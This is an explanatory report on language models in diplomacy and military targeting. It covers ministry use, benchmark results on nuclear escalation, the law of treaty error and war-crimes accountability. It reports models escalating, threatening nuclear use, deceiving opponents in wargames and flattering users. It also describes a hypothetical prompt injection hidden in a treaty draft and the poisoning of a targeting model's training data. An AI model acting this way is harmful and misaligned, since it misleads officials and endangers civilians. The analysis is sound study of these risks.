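The case for forecasting is still strong because it is cheap. PRIO's project to extend VIEWS to humanitarian needs has a grant of $700,000 over 30 months, and anyone can use the forecasts for free. *Beyond Closed Doors* (2025) cites estimates that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, and up to $103 in those with it. These estimates depend on guesses about wars that did not happen, but prevention could pay off even if returns were much lower. Suppose a system issues 20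 warnings, of which 19 are false alarms and one is of a war that would cost $1 billion. Sending a $2 million mission in response to every warning would cost $40 million. If mediation stops such a war one time in five, the expected saving is $200 million.

Six months' warning also gives an envoy time to meet each side separately, find out what they want and arrange talks before either has mobilised. Automatic funding of the kind FAO is considering could help here too, since donors would agree to the trigger before they knew which crisis would need the money. The envoy's access is harder to arrange in advance, because a government can refuse a UN visit that it regards as interference in its internal affairs, even when the forecast risk of conflict is high.

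## What happens when diplomats rely on language models?

Diplomats who rely on language models can read and write much more, but a model's mistakes may reach a minister in what looks like ordinary staff work. In simulated crises, models have threatened or used nuclear weapons far more readily than real governments do, although small changes to the instructions can change the results drastically. If a state agrees to a treaty because a model summarised it wrongly, the treaty will probably still bind the state.

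### What foreign ministries use them for

The US State Department has published more about its language models than most foreign ministries. Its chatbot, StateChat, helps staff research and draft cables, the formal reports that embassies send home. According to Briefly's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks*, StateChat also translates and answers questions about the department's manual, and the department wants to add agents that can carry out tasks such as filing a leave request. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) reported that StateChat would also help pick the members of promotion panels, which influence who will be an ambassador in ten years' time.

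The Technology Modernization Fund projects that StateChat will save nearly 2 million staff hours in 2026. Averaged over 62,000 users, that is about 37 minutes a week each, well below the two hours users report. Either the projection leaves out some uses, or many employees use it rarely and a smaller group depends on it heavily.

At least in what they disclose, some other ministries have been more cautious and have kept people responsible for the words the public receives. Britain's Foreign Office uses a language model to match written questions from citizens abroad with answers staff have already approved. Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced an AI-generated spokesperson, Victoria Shi, in May 2024 to present consular news, but said that people write and check the statements.

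Ministries say much less about how they prepare for negotiations. A diplomat could ask a model to list the other side's past statements, suggest compromise wording or play the other delegation in a rehearsal, but outsiders rarely learn who does this or how well it works. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 research records and found only 12 papers on evaluating AI for foreign policy. They argue that the most consequential uses are the least visible because governments and suppliers both have reasons to keep failures secret.

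### Early crisis simulations

Most of the public evidence comes from simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Even when a simulation began without a conflict, GPT-3.5 launched an average of 1.2 nuclear strikes, or 0.21 per cent of its actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none.

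The study's main measure is harder to interpret. It assigned minus 2 points to each peaceful action, 4 to posturing, 28 to violence and 60 to a nuclear strike, then added them up. A country could therefore cancel out a nuclear strike with 30 peaceful actions. In the simulations that began peacefully, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama 2 only 4.4, although GPT-4 used no violence and Llama 2 sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because it took far more actions overall, including posturing.

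*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with more than 100 national security experts in a two-move crisis between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but how aggressive they were depended on whether they first simulated a discussion among the players or just stated what the team would do. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction, and the models could not reflect the players' different backgrounds.

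A model that always recommends restraint is not necessarily a safe adviser. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a 2023 wargame in which a human team and an AI system each ran the American side of a crisis over Taiwan, while people played China. The human team was consistently more aggressive than the AI. China backed down against the humans but invaded Taiwan in the final turn against the AI, according to the National Security Institute's *NSI Cyber and Tech Center Publishes New Report* (2024). One game cannot show that the AI's caution caused the invasion.

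### Nuclear crises in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Only some games had a deadline.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models, no deadline | 100% | 0% | 25% |
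| Games won against other models, with a deadline | 33% | 75% | 38% |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached full nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most under deadlines. Without one, it was so restrained that its opponents learned to exploit it, but it escalated suddenly when it was about to lose at a deadline. The main text attributes both of its full nuclear wars to a rule that sometimes replaced a move with a more aggressive one, although some footnotes describe them as the model's own choices. Because the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

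None of the models ever made a concession. They could choose from eight, ranging from a minimal concession to surrender, but at most they returned to the starting position. Real leaders do make concessions. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, which helped the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdraw his own from Cuba. A diplomat who asked one of these models for options might never have seen that concession.

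Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the newest large test, which uses separate questions instead of playing out a crisis. They varied the country advised and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but the models chose to threaten nuclear use in 8 to 22 per cent.

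The answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, with the options in random order, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks only once sees a confident recommendation and no sign that asking again might produce a contradictory one.

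### How the question shapes the answer

Models can choose only from the options a test allows. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), an older CSIS test, put 400 scenarios to seven models. Some scenarios offered only force or no force, while others added a threat of force. Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to escalate when it had two options but mostly chose the threat when it had three. All seven models also recommended major interventions in other countries less often when a limited intervention was available.

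In the 2026 benchmark's arms-control questions, models could only cooperate or refuse, and two of them refused about 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated a small sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, and arms-control diplomats spend most of their time negotiating such conditions. Some of the refusals in the main test may therefore reflect the missing option more than hostility to arms control.

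A model's advice can depend on the language of the prompt. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. In the prompt, the leadership expected to win and a launch guaranteed victory, with no mention of civilians. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of English runs but only 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When its side was already winning, it recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs. Adding an instruction to write its analysis in English raised that to 93 per cent, while an instruction to write it in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, produced 37 per cent. Several other models recommended a launch nearly every time in any language.

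A ministry could therefore change the advice it receives by changing a setting that nobody considers political. But Touchent's test provides little evidence of how often a model would recommend a launch in a real crisis, because the prompt removed most of the reasons not to launch. Payne's games also pushed the players in a particular direction, since one leader's profile described him as unpredictable and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again.

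Decisions in a simulation have no real consequences. Rivera and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences, but a prompt cannot reproduce a leader's fear of being wrong. Human wargamers don't face real stakes either, so it is very useful to compare models with people playing the same game. The 2026 nuclear benchmark has no human answers, so it cannot show whether its models threaten nuclear use more often than experts would.

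These tests show no simple trend. The models Payne tested were far more capable than GPT-3.5 and used nuclear weapons in most of their games, but the games were designed around nuclear crises and ended with a winner. In the 2026 benchmark, models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always avoided nuclear use. Newer models evidently still make nuclear threats readily, and deadlines or a demand to win can push some of them much further. None of these tests covers the stronger models that developers have since released.

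### Rehearsing a negotiation

Software can negotiate well in a game with fixed rules. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a separate planning system, ranked in the top 10 per cent of players in an online league of the board game Diplomacy, where players form and break alliances through private messages. Real negotiators, however, can add a new issue, bring in another country or change the rules of the talks, and each side hides what it would accept.

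Diplomats can still practice against a model that plays the other delegation, since it can raise objections they had not considered. It is less reliable for predicting what the other delegation will do. The models in Payne's games generally forecast their opponents' moves well, but failed at some of the most important moments. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real attack, predicted another threat anyway, and lost to a nuclear strike on that turn. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-control, but Claude's private reasoning suggested that it was deliberate.

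A diplomat who rehearses with a model may learn how the model negotiates and mistake this for knowledge of how a particular minister would. Someone who has met that minister may know that he never concedes anything before having lunch with his own delegation, a habit unlikely to appear in any document.

### When the model agrees with the user

AI companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward models for agreeing with the user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. If a desk officer asks, "Why is the neighbour's ceasefire offer a trick?", a model that accepts the premise will produce plausible reasons. The same model may give a balanced answer if the officer asks what the offer contains and what would show whether it is sincere.

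A language model's tendency to agree with its user is harder to notice across a whole ministry. If ten officers who share the minister's suspicions each ask the model a question in the same way, the minister receives ten well-argued papers that agree. These may look like independent assessments, although the officers all started from the same assumption and used the same software. A dissenting officer could also use the model to write a better dissent, so the risk is smaller in a ministry that encourages disagreement.

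### When rivals use the same model

Two rival governments may also rely on the same model, or on models with similar training. Pozniak and Sania warn that shared suppliers could cause ministries and their allies to make the same mistakes at the same time. If a model tends to interpret troop movements as bluffing, for instance, each government may expect the other to back down. One government could study the model to predict the advice its rival will receive.

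The same model can give rival states different advice. In the 2026 benchmark, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. In the 2025 benchmark's escalation scenarios, models tended to recommend force more often to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. Some of these differences may be sensible because states have different weapons and doctrines, but diplomats should not assume that a model treats their country as it treats others.

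Payne also had each model play one game against itself. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game in seven, while two copies of GPT-5.2 continued for 40 turns. One game per model proves little, but the results suggest that using the same model on both sides can make a crisis calmer or more dangerous, depending on the model.

### Institutional memory and foreign suppliers

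The State Department's *AI For Declassification* (2024) describes cables as the authoritative reporting by American posts overseas. Officials may consult one decades later to find out what a foreign minister said and how he said it. Suppose a minister pauses for a long time before telling an ambassador that he "could live with" a border commission. The ambassador's cable might record the pause. A model working from a transcript would probably write that the minister supports a commission, and a later model summarising a year of cables might go further and list the commission as agreed.

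Search tools can also recover forgotten knowledge. An officer new to a post may find in minutes a 1998 cable that nobody in the embassy remembers. This works only if the original has been kept and records what the ambassador noticed, so the benefit depends on people continuing to write some records themselves.

A ministry can also lose a tool it depends on. When President Trump directed agencies to cancel Anthropic's contracts, the State Department replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*, GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, about a year before Claude's. Unless someone gave it newer documents, GPT-4.1 would have had no information about the fall of Syrian president Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

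Other governments face an added risk because their supplier is subject to a foreign state. In July 2026, after the United States had temporarily restricted foreign access to advanced models, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable telling diplomats to reject claims that Washington had an "off switch" for AI, according to La Nación's *Marco Rubio niega tener un “interruptor de apagado” sobre la IA* (2026). Europeans had warned about their dependence on American technology. The temporary restrictions make that worry reasonable even if no literal switch exists, because a delegation could lose its translation and drafting tools during talks with the country that supplies them.

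Running a model on the ministry's own computers reduces this risk, but a small ministry may only be able to afford a small model. In the 2025 benchmark, the smallest version of Llama 3.1 chose force 26 percentage points more often than a larger version did when it could have chosen a threat instead. A ministry would have to test the model it can run, because results for a bigger one may not apply.

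### Who can commit a state to a treaty?

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the main rules on how states make, interpret and leave treaties. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit a state because of their office, while other negotiators generally need a document called "full powers". An AI agent has neither the office nor the document. If an embassy's software replied "we accept" to a draft treaty without anyone's authority, the reply would have no legal effect under Article 8 unless the state later confirmed it. The government should still correct the mistake quickly, since acting as though the treaty were in force could amount to confirmation.

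The more likely danger is that an authorised person signs something the software wrote. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed minutes of a meeting about a territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later said he had meant only to record a political understanding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes were a binding international agreement because they listed commitments the governments had accepted. An AI meeting assistant that turns "we will look into it" into "the parties agree to" could create the same problem if ministers sign its summary without reading it closely.

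The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to perform their treaties in good faith (Article 26) and to interpret the terms in good faith according to their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose (Article 31). A state's private summary does not change that meaning. If the wording is ambiguous, Article 32 allows a court to consult the negotiating records, but the court will give little weight to a note that only one side saw.

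Translations can mislead in the same way. Article 33 treats all authentic language versions of a treaty as equally authoritative, and courts try to reconcile them. In the LaGrand case (2001), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether its own interim orders were binding. The English text of its Statute referred to measures that "ought" to be taken, while the French text used the stronger "doivent". The Court concluded from the Statute's purpose that the orders were binding. A diplomat who read only a machine translation into a third language might not have known that the two texts differed.

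### A treaty signed on a false summary

Suppose a small coastal state, Oskia, negotiates a fishing treaty with a larger one, Veldan. The treaty lets Veldan's fleet catch 40,000 tonnes a year in Oskia's waters in return for a fee. An early draft cut the quota to 15,000 tonnes if fish stocks fell below a set level. On the last night of the talks, Veldan insisted on removing that clause, and an exhausted Oskian negotiator gave way.

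Oskia's ministry uses a language model to summarise the 180-page final text. The folder still contains the early draft, and the model produces a summary in which the quota falls automatically if stocks decline. The minister repeats this to parliament, which approves the treaty, and Oskia ratifies it. Two years later the stocks collapse. Oskia demands a cut to 15,000 tonnes, and Veldan points to the final text.

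Article 48 lets a state invoke an error to invalidate its consent to a treaty if the error concerned a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist when the treaty was concluded and that formed an essential basis of its consent. Oskia could probably show that the automatic cut was essential, because the minister told parliament about it. But it would struggle to show that the treaty's own contents were the kind of "fact or situation" the article covers. States have rarely invoked error, and most known cases involved mistakes in maps.

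Even if Oskia overcame that difficulty, it could not rely on Article 48 if it had contributed to the error by its own conduct or had notice of a possible error. Oskia chose the software, left the old draft in the folder and had the correct text. Its own negotiator had agreed to remove the clause. Language models are widely known to make mistakes, which would also count against Oskia.

The International Court of Justice took a strict view in the Temple of Preah Vihear case (1962), saying that a party cannot plead an error it could have avoided. A map from the early 1900s placed the temple in Cambodia, although the treaty's boundary was supposed to follow a watershed that Thailand said put the temple on its side. Thailand argued that it had accepted the map by mistake. The Court rejected this because Thai officials had seen the map and could have noticed where it put the temple. Oskia could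 likewise have avoided its error by reading one article.

The result could be different if the mistake had another cause:

| What went wrong | Vienna Convention | Could Oskia escape the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own software misreported the treaty | Article 48, error | Probably not |
| Both states relied on a joint fish survey with a hidden error | Article 48, error | Possibly, if the survey was essential and nobody had reason to doubt it |
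| Veldan hid instructions in the draft to make Oskia's software omit a clause | Article 49, fraud | Probably, if Oskia could prove it |
| The printed text left out a word that both sides had agreed | Article 79, correction | No, but the states would correct the text |

The hidden-instruction case is technically realistic because text that a human reader cannot see may influence a model that processes the document. Unlike Article 48, Article 49 has no exception for a careless victim, so Oskia's failure to read the draft would matter less.

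If none of these rules helps, Oskia can try to renegotiate, use any right of withdrawal in the treaty, or argue that Veldan's other duties to conserve fish limit what it may catch. Oskia also has to act promptly once it discovers the mistake, because under Article 45 a state that learns of an error but keeps treating the treaty as valid, for instance by collecting the annual fee, may lose the right to challenge it.

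### What small delegations stand to gain

Oskia used a language model because it had too few people, and refusing to use one would not have solved that problem. Suppose a conference has eight working groups, and each produces a 20-page revised draft every night. One person reading at three minutes a page would need eight hours to read all 160 pages. A large country can send a specialist to each group, but a delegation of three has to choose which five groups to leave uncovered.

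Software that compares each draft with the previous one might reduce the 160 pages to 15 pages of changes, which one delegate could check against the originals in 45 minutes. The delegation could then ask to speak to the chair before a harmful clause becomes hard to remove. In Oskia's case, the comparison would have shown that the quota clause had been deleted, and a delegate could have confirmed this in a minute. Checking a summary of the treaty would have taken longer.

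Models can also translate drafts for delegates who are not fluent in the language of the talks, and find what a country said about the same issue ten years ago. One State Department pilot translated, digitised and extracted data from more than 115,000 documents, according to a version of the *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) that ChatGPT compiled from the original. The tools could help a small ministry even more, because it may have no archivist or translator.

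Small states have often relied on summaries from allies, campaign groups or conference hosts, all with their own interests. A language model may make more random mistakes than an ally's lawyer but be less likely to leave out a clause that the ally wants hidden. Several small delegations could divide up the important passages and check one another's summaries, as many island states already do when they share negotiators at climate talks. At least one person who understands the treaty would still have to read the final text before the minister signs it.

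## Who is responsible when an AI-assisted decision breaks the law?

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever software they used. Convicting a person is much harder, because the International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires intent and knowledge, and someone who sincerely trusted a wrong recommendation may have had neither. The more staff depend on a system, the stronger this defence becomes. Software companies are even harder to hold liable. Victims who receive money often get it without any admission that the state broke the law.

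### The state

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I and customary law, a state is responsible for what its soldiers do, even when they disobey orders. If a supplier's engineers adjusted a targeting model on the army's instructions during a war, their conduct would normally be attributed to the state too. The legal scholar Pacholska argues that military AI raises no unique issues in the law of state responsibility, although some of it complicates individual responsibility.

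A state can be responsible for many breaches without proof of intent. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility contain no general requirement of fault, so whether fault matters depends on the rule in question. For example, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, and a court can compare the checks staff made with those they could have made. Buying software that its maker advertises as lawful does not fulfil this duty. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn that states may rely too heavily on industry to make military AI "lawful by design". Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the ban on attacking civilians if it attacks them through an honest and reasonable mistake.

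Proof is a bigger problem than the legal standard. To show that staff failed to verify a target, an investigator may need the image the analyst saw, the version of the model, any warnings on the screen and the time the analyst spent. The state that carried out the strike holds all of this. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the place where the mines lay. A court might allow the same when a state has exclusive control of its software records, but this would extend the precedent.

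Software can also create evidence against the state that uses it. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes tools that model how damage to one system, such as electricity, spreads to others. If a state's own model predicted that its strike on a substation would cut off a hospital's water, the state could hardly call that result unforeseeable.

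Even a state with a well-proven claim needs a court that can hear it. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua case, and in 2018 announced that it was ending the treaty Iran had used to bring the Oil Platforms case. Iran therefore has no obvious way to take the Minab strike there.

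### What the Rome Statute requires of individuals

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, defines intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge includes awareness that a circumstance exists, for example, that the people in a building are civilians.

War crimes involving decisions to attack are almost always defined by conduct rather than result, as Corn (2024) notes in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*. Someone who deliberately fires at a school may be guilty even if the shot misses, while someone who kills 100 children through an honest mistake may not be.

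Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, explains that the mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable. Judges may still doubt that the accused really held a very unreasonable belief.

A separate crime covers attacks that the perpetrator knows will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A footnote to the ICC's definition requires the perpetrator to have personally judged the harm excessive. A commander who accepted every strike below a casualty cut-off may never have made that judgement. Over-dependence on the cut-off would then be a reason to acquit, even though the commander had a duty to make the judgement.

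### One strike, three suspects

Suppose software marks a large building in a crowded district as a weapons store, based on its size, heat and traffic. The building is actually a shelter for displaced families, and the strike kills 40 people. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) opens with a similar example. Suppose the operator approved the target in 30 seconds. The commander had told each operator to clear 100 recommendations a shift, and had read a report showing that 10 of the last 50 buildings marked as weapons stores were civilian. The designer, who works for the supplier, knew that the model was trained on warehouses in another country and performed badly in crowded districts.

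| Suspect | What they must have known for an ICC conviction | What would make them reckless | What would make them negligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | That the building housed civilians | Knowing the label might well be wrong and approving it without good reason | Missing signs that a careful operator would have noticed |
| Commander, for the order itself | That the strike would hit civilians, at least as a practical certainty | Reading the error report and still allowing unchecked approvals | Never asking how often the software was wrong |
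| Designer, as an accomplice | That the users intended to commit a crime or, under a stricter rule, also meaning to help them | Knowing that mislabelled shelters were likely and supplying the model anyway | Failing to test the model in crowded districts |

The ICC would probably acquit the operator if she believed the label. If she had seen children in the yard on video, she would have had the required knowledge. She might also suspect the truth and close the video so that she could later deny knowing. Coco discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Tim McFarland to treat such "wilful blindness" as knowledge, but no ICC judgment had adopted it by 2023. Even if the court adopted it, prosecutors would have to show that she intended to attack civilians.

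The commander could face a second charge. Under Article 28, military commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by subordinates under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This standard is lower than intent, but it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, so it does not cover an operator's honest mistake.

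Two lawyers, Scharf and Bazzy, propose treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to train, monitor and correct the software much as they do soldiers, and would be liable for faults they should have known about. Scharf and Bazzy would apply the same rules to developers and procurement officers, whom they regard as commanders in practice.

The proposal would encourage commanders to look for errors, but it stretches the rule a long way. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, objects that software is a tool and cannot form the intent needed to commit a crime. A developer in a distant office also has no power to stop a strike or punish anyone for it. The Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, so it would be safer for states to amend the law than to rely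 on judges to adapt it. Command responsibility already applies if operators knowingly misuse the software to attack civilians and their commander ignores it.

The designer may also escape liability, because an accomplice must assist someone's crime, and if the operator and commander made honest mistakes, there may be no crime to assist. The result is different if someone deliberately causes the error. Coco gives the example of a cyber specialist who corrupts the training data of an enemy's software so that it will attack hospitals, and suggests the specialist could be guilty as the direct perpetrator.

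### Is unchecked approval reckless?

Approving AI recommendations without checking them can be reckless if the person knows of a substantial risk that the recommendations are wrong and has no good reason to take it. An operator with ten seconds to stop an incoming rocket may have a good reason, but a commander with a week to check a fixed building does not.

In the example, any one strike on a "weapons store" has a one-in-five chance of hitting a civilian building, far short of the ICC's standard. Over 20 strikes, the chance of hitting at least one rises to about 99 per cent, so a prosecutor could argue that a commander who approved the whole series knew this would happen. But any commander who orders enough strikes knows that some will be mistakes, and this does not make every air campaign a crime. This commander also wanted each building to be a weapons store. The known error rate is therefore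 much better evidence of recklessness than of intent. The same would apply to Lavender if, as the officers claim, Israel's army knew it was wrong about one name in ten.

Automation bias also makes recklessness harder to prove. Someone who trusts a system completely may never think about the risk of error, and Coco concludes that this would normally rule out recklessness. An operator who doubts the software but approves its output to keep up with the queue is easier to convict than one who never doubts it. Telling staff about a system's known errors can therefore make it harder for them to claim later that they did not know, as well as making them more careful.

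As with the Minab strike, whether recklessness is enough to convict depends on the court. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it in the case of Stanislav Galić, whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo for nearly two years. That was a long campaign of terror, so the case is a poor guide to how judges would treat a commander who wrongly trusted software. The ICC generally requires the accused to have been nearly certain that the harm would follow. In two judgments, its judges accepted the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence of intent, but the accused still had to know that civilians were there.

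Judges may also hesitate to infer guilt from error rates. In 2011 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly because it treated shells landing more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of unlawful shelling. The appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two, finding that the trial judges had not justified the 200-metre figure. A prosecutor who relied on a targeting model's error rate would have to explain what rate was acceptable and why.

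Chatham House notes that domestic law may require less than intent for a conviction, although it considers liability without any fault hard to reconcile with the gravity of an international crime. Military law can also punish carelessness as a breach of duty. In 2015 the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that the attack was unintentional.

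### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some lawyers argue that AI creates a "responsibility gap", in which a machine contributes to an unlawful death but no person is guilty. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls for rules that reach beyond individual intent. He cites a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut and an autonomous drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The Asser Institute says the second drone was Russian. The soldiers were presumably lawful targets, so only the civilian deaths clearly raise the question of who is responsible.

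Decision-support systems create a different difficulty, which Coco calls the "problem of many hands". A data labeller, an engineer, a procurement officer, an analyst and a commander may each make a small mistake without knowing enough to be guilty. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) adds that software influences the decision before people make it, by determining which options they see.

The usual reply is that people chose the system, the settings and the pace of work. In the shelter example, the commander set the quota that left operators so little time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) states that deliberately reducing the time for verification cannot excuse a failure to take precautions. This reply is strong for establishing the state's responsibility, because the state's duty covers the whole operation, but weaker in a criminal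 trial, because choosing a fast pace is not the same as intending to attack civilians.

The accountability gap existed before AI. After the Belgrade embassy bombing of 1999, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor recommended against holding the aircrew or senior leaders criminally responsible, because others had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one employee and reprimanded six. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, argues that human and machine errors are increasingly hard to separate, and that accountability should cover the errors of the whole system of people and software.

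Some AI-assisted strikes leave no gap in responsibility. In late 2023, according to Scharf and Bazzy, Israel used an AI audio tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. The military approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Scharf and Bazzy argue that reliance on the tool complicates accountability, but whoever approved the strike after hearing the warnings could not easily blame the software for the civilian deaths. The legal dispute would be about whether the expected deaths were clearly excessive.

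### Companies and the people who run them

The ICC can try only people, so it could prosecute a software company's director but not the company. *Contemporary accomplices*, an October 2026 article by Rosa Villar Orero on the ICRC's law blog, examines the potential liability of targeting-system providers. That liability depends largely on two paragraphs of Article 25 of the Rome Statute.

Article 25(3)(c) covers those who help with a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Few suppliers would meet this test, since most sell software to make money. Article 25(3)(d) covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, even if they merely know that the group intends to commit it. Rethinking SLIC's *An Arms Trade Case at the International Criminal Court* argues that lawyers often overlook this provision and wrongly treat purpose as the only test. Coco writes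 that Article 25(3)(d) may cover a supplier who knowingly maintains an AI system for a client planning crimes.

Even this route is harder to use when the client depends too much on AI. An army that sincerely but foolishly trusts its targeting software has no criminal plan for the supplier to know about. The supplier is more exposed to liability if an army deliberately uses accurate software to attack civilians.

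AI suppliers may learn more about such use than a rifle manufacturer would. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) notes that many AI products need constant monitoring, updates and refinement during use, and that some armies will depend on suppliers' advice to run them. An engineer who adjusts a model every week during a war may see what it is targeting. The ICC prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes also allows the office to contact companies and put them "on notice" of their alleged involvement, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute*. A director who kept supplying an army after such a notice would find it harder to claim ignorance, though the notice would not prove that the army had criminal plans.

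National courts have convicted suppliers before. Dutch courts convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals that Saddam Hussein's government used to make mustard gas. Software that can also find lawful targets would be harder to link to a crime. In Sweden, two executives of the oil company Lundin went on trial in 2023 for aiding war crimes in what is now South Sudan, as Gauld (2025) describes in *Corporate Responsibility and Accountability in Armed Conflict*. Gauld considers such prosecutions more promising than lawsuits in the United States, where judges and governments have made it harder to sue companies over abuses abroad.

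Under humanitarian law, a company's staff and property can also become lawful targets. SIPRI cites Iran's 2026 strikes on Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which also provided many civilian services. A data centre that runs an army's targeting software could be a military objective, though an attacker would still have to weigh the harm to civilians. Its staff remain civilians, but an engineer who helps direct a particular attack could lose protection while doing so.

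### What courts have done and what victims can get

No court is known to have convicted anyone over an AI-assisted strike. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests that the warrants against Israel's prime minister and former defence minister could let the ICC examine such strikes. The charges include responsibility, as civilian superiors, for intentional attacks on civilians. The judges said the prosecutor's material supported findings on only two such attacks, and no public evidence links either to AI. The ICC also cannot try defendants in their absence.

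The International Criminal Court has even less power to act in the Minab case, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute. Iran could accept the Court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, or the Security Council could refer the case, though the United States could veto a referral.

The closest precedent for a lawsuit over military software is the case brought by relatives of some victims of Iran Air Flight 655 after it was shot down. They sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because American law bars claims arising from combat, and it applied the same reasoning to the companies. Iran brought its own claim at the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability.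 Families received $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others.

Victims can rarely claim compensation themselves. Article 91 requires a state that breaks the rules to pay compensation where the case demands it, but governments have usually settled these claims between themselves. Courts in the victims' own country generally cannot hear claims against the foreign state because it has immunity. In Germany v. Italy (2012), the International Court of Justice confirmed that this immunity covers the acts of armed forces during war. *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts* describes people caught up in wars as having "little to no remedy" for violations of their human rights.

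The ICC can order reparations only after a conviction, and the amounts can be small. In 2017 it awarded 297 victims of an attack on the Congolese village of Bogoro a symbolic $250 each, along with collective help such as housing and education. Armies sometimes make voluntary payments more quickly. After the Kunduz hospital attack, the United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured.

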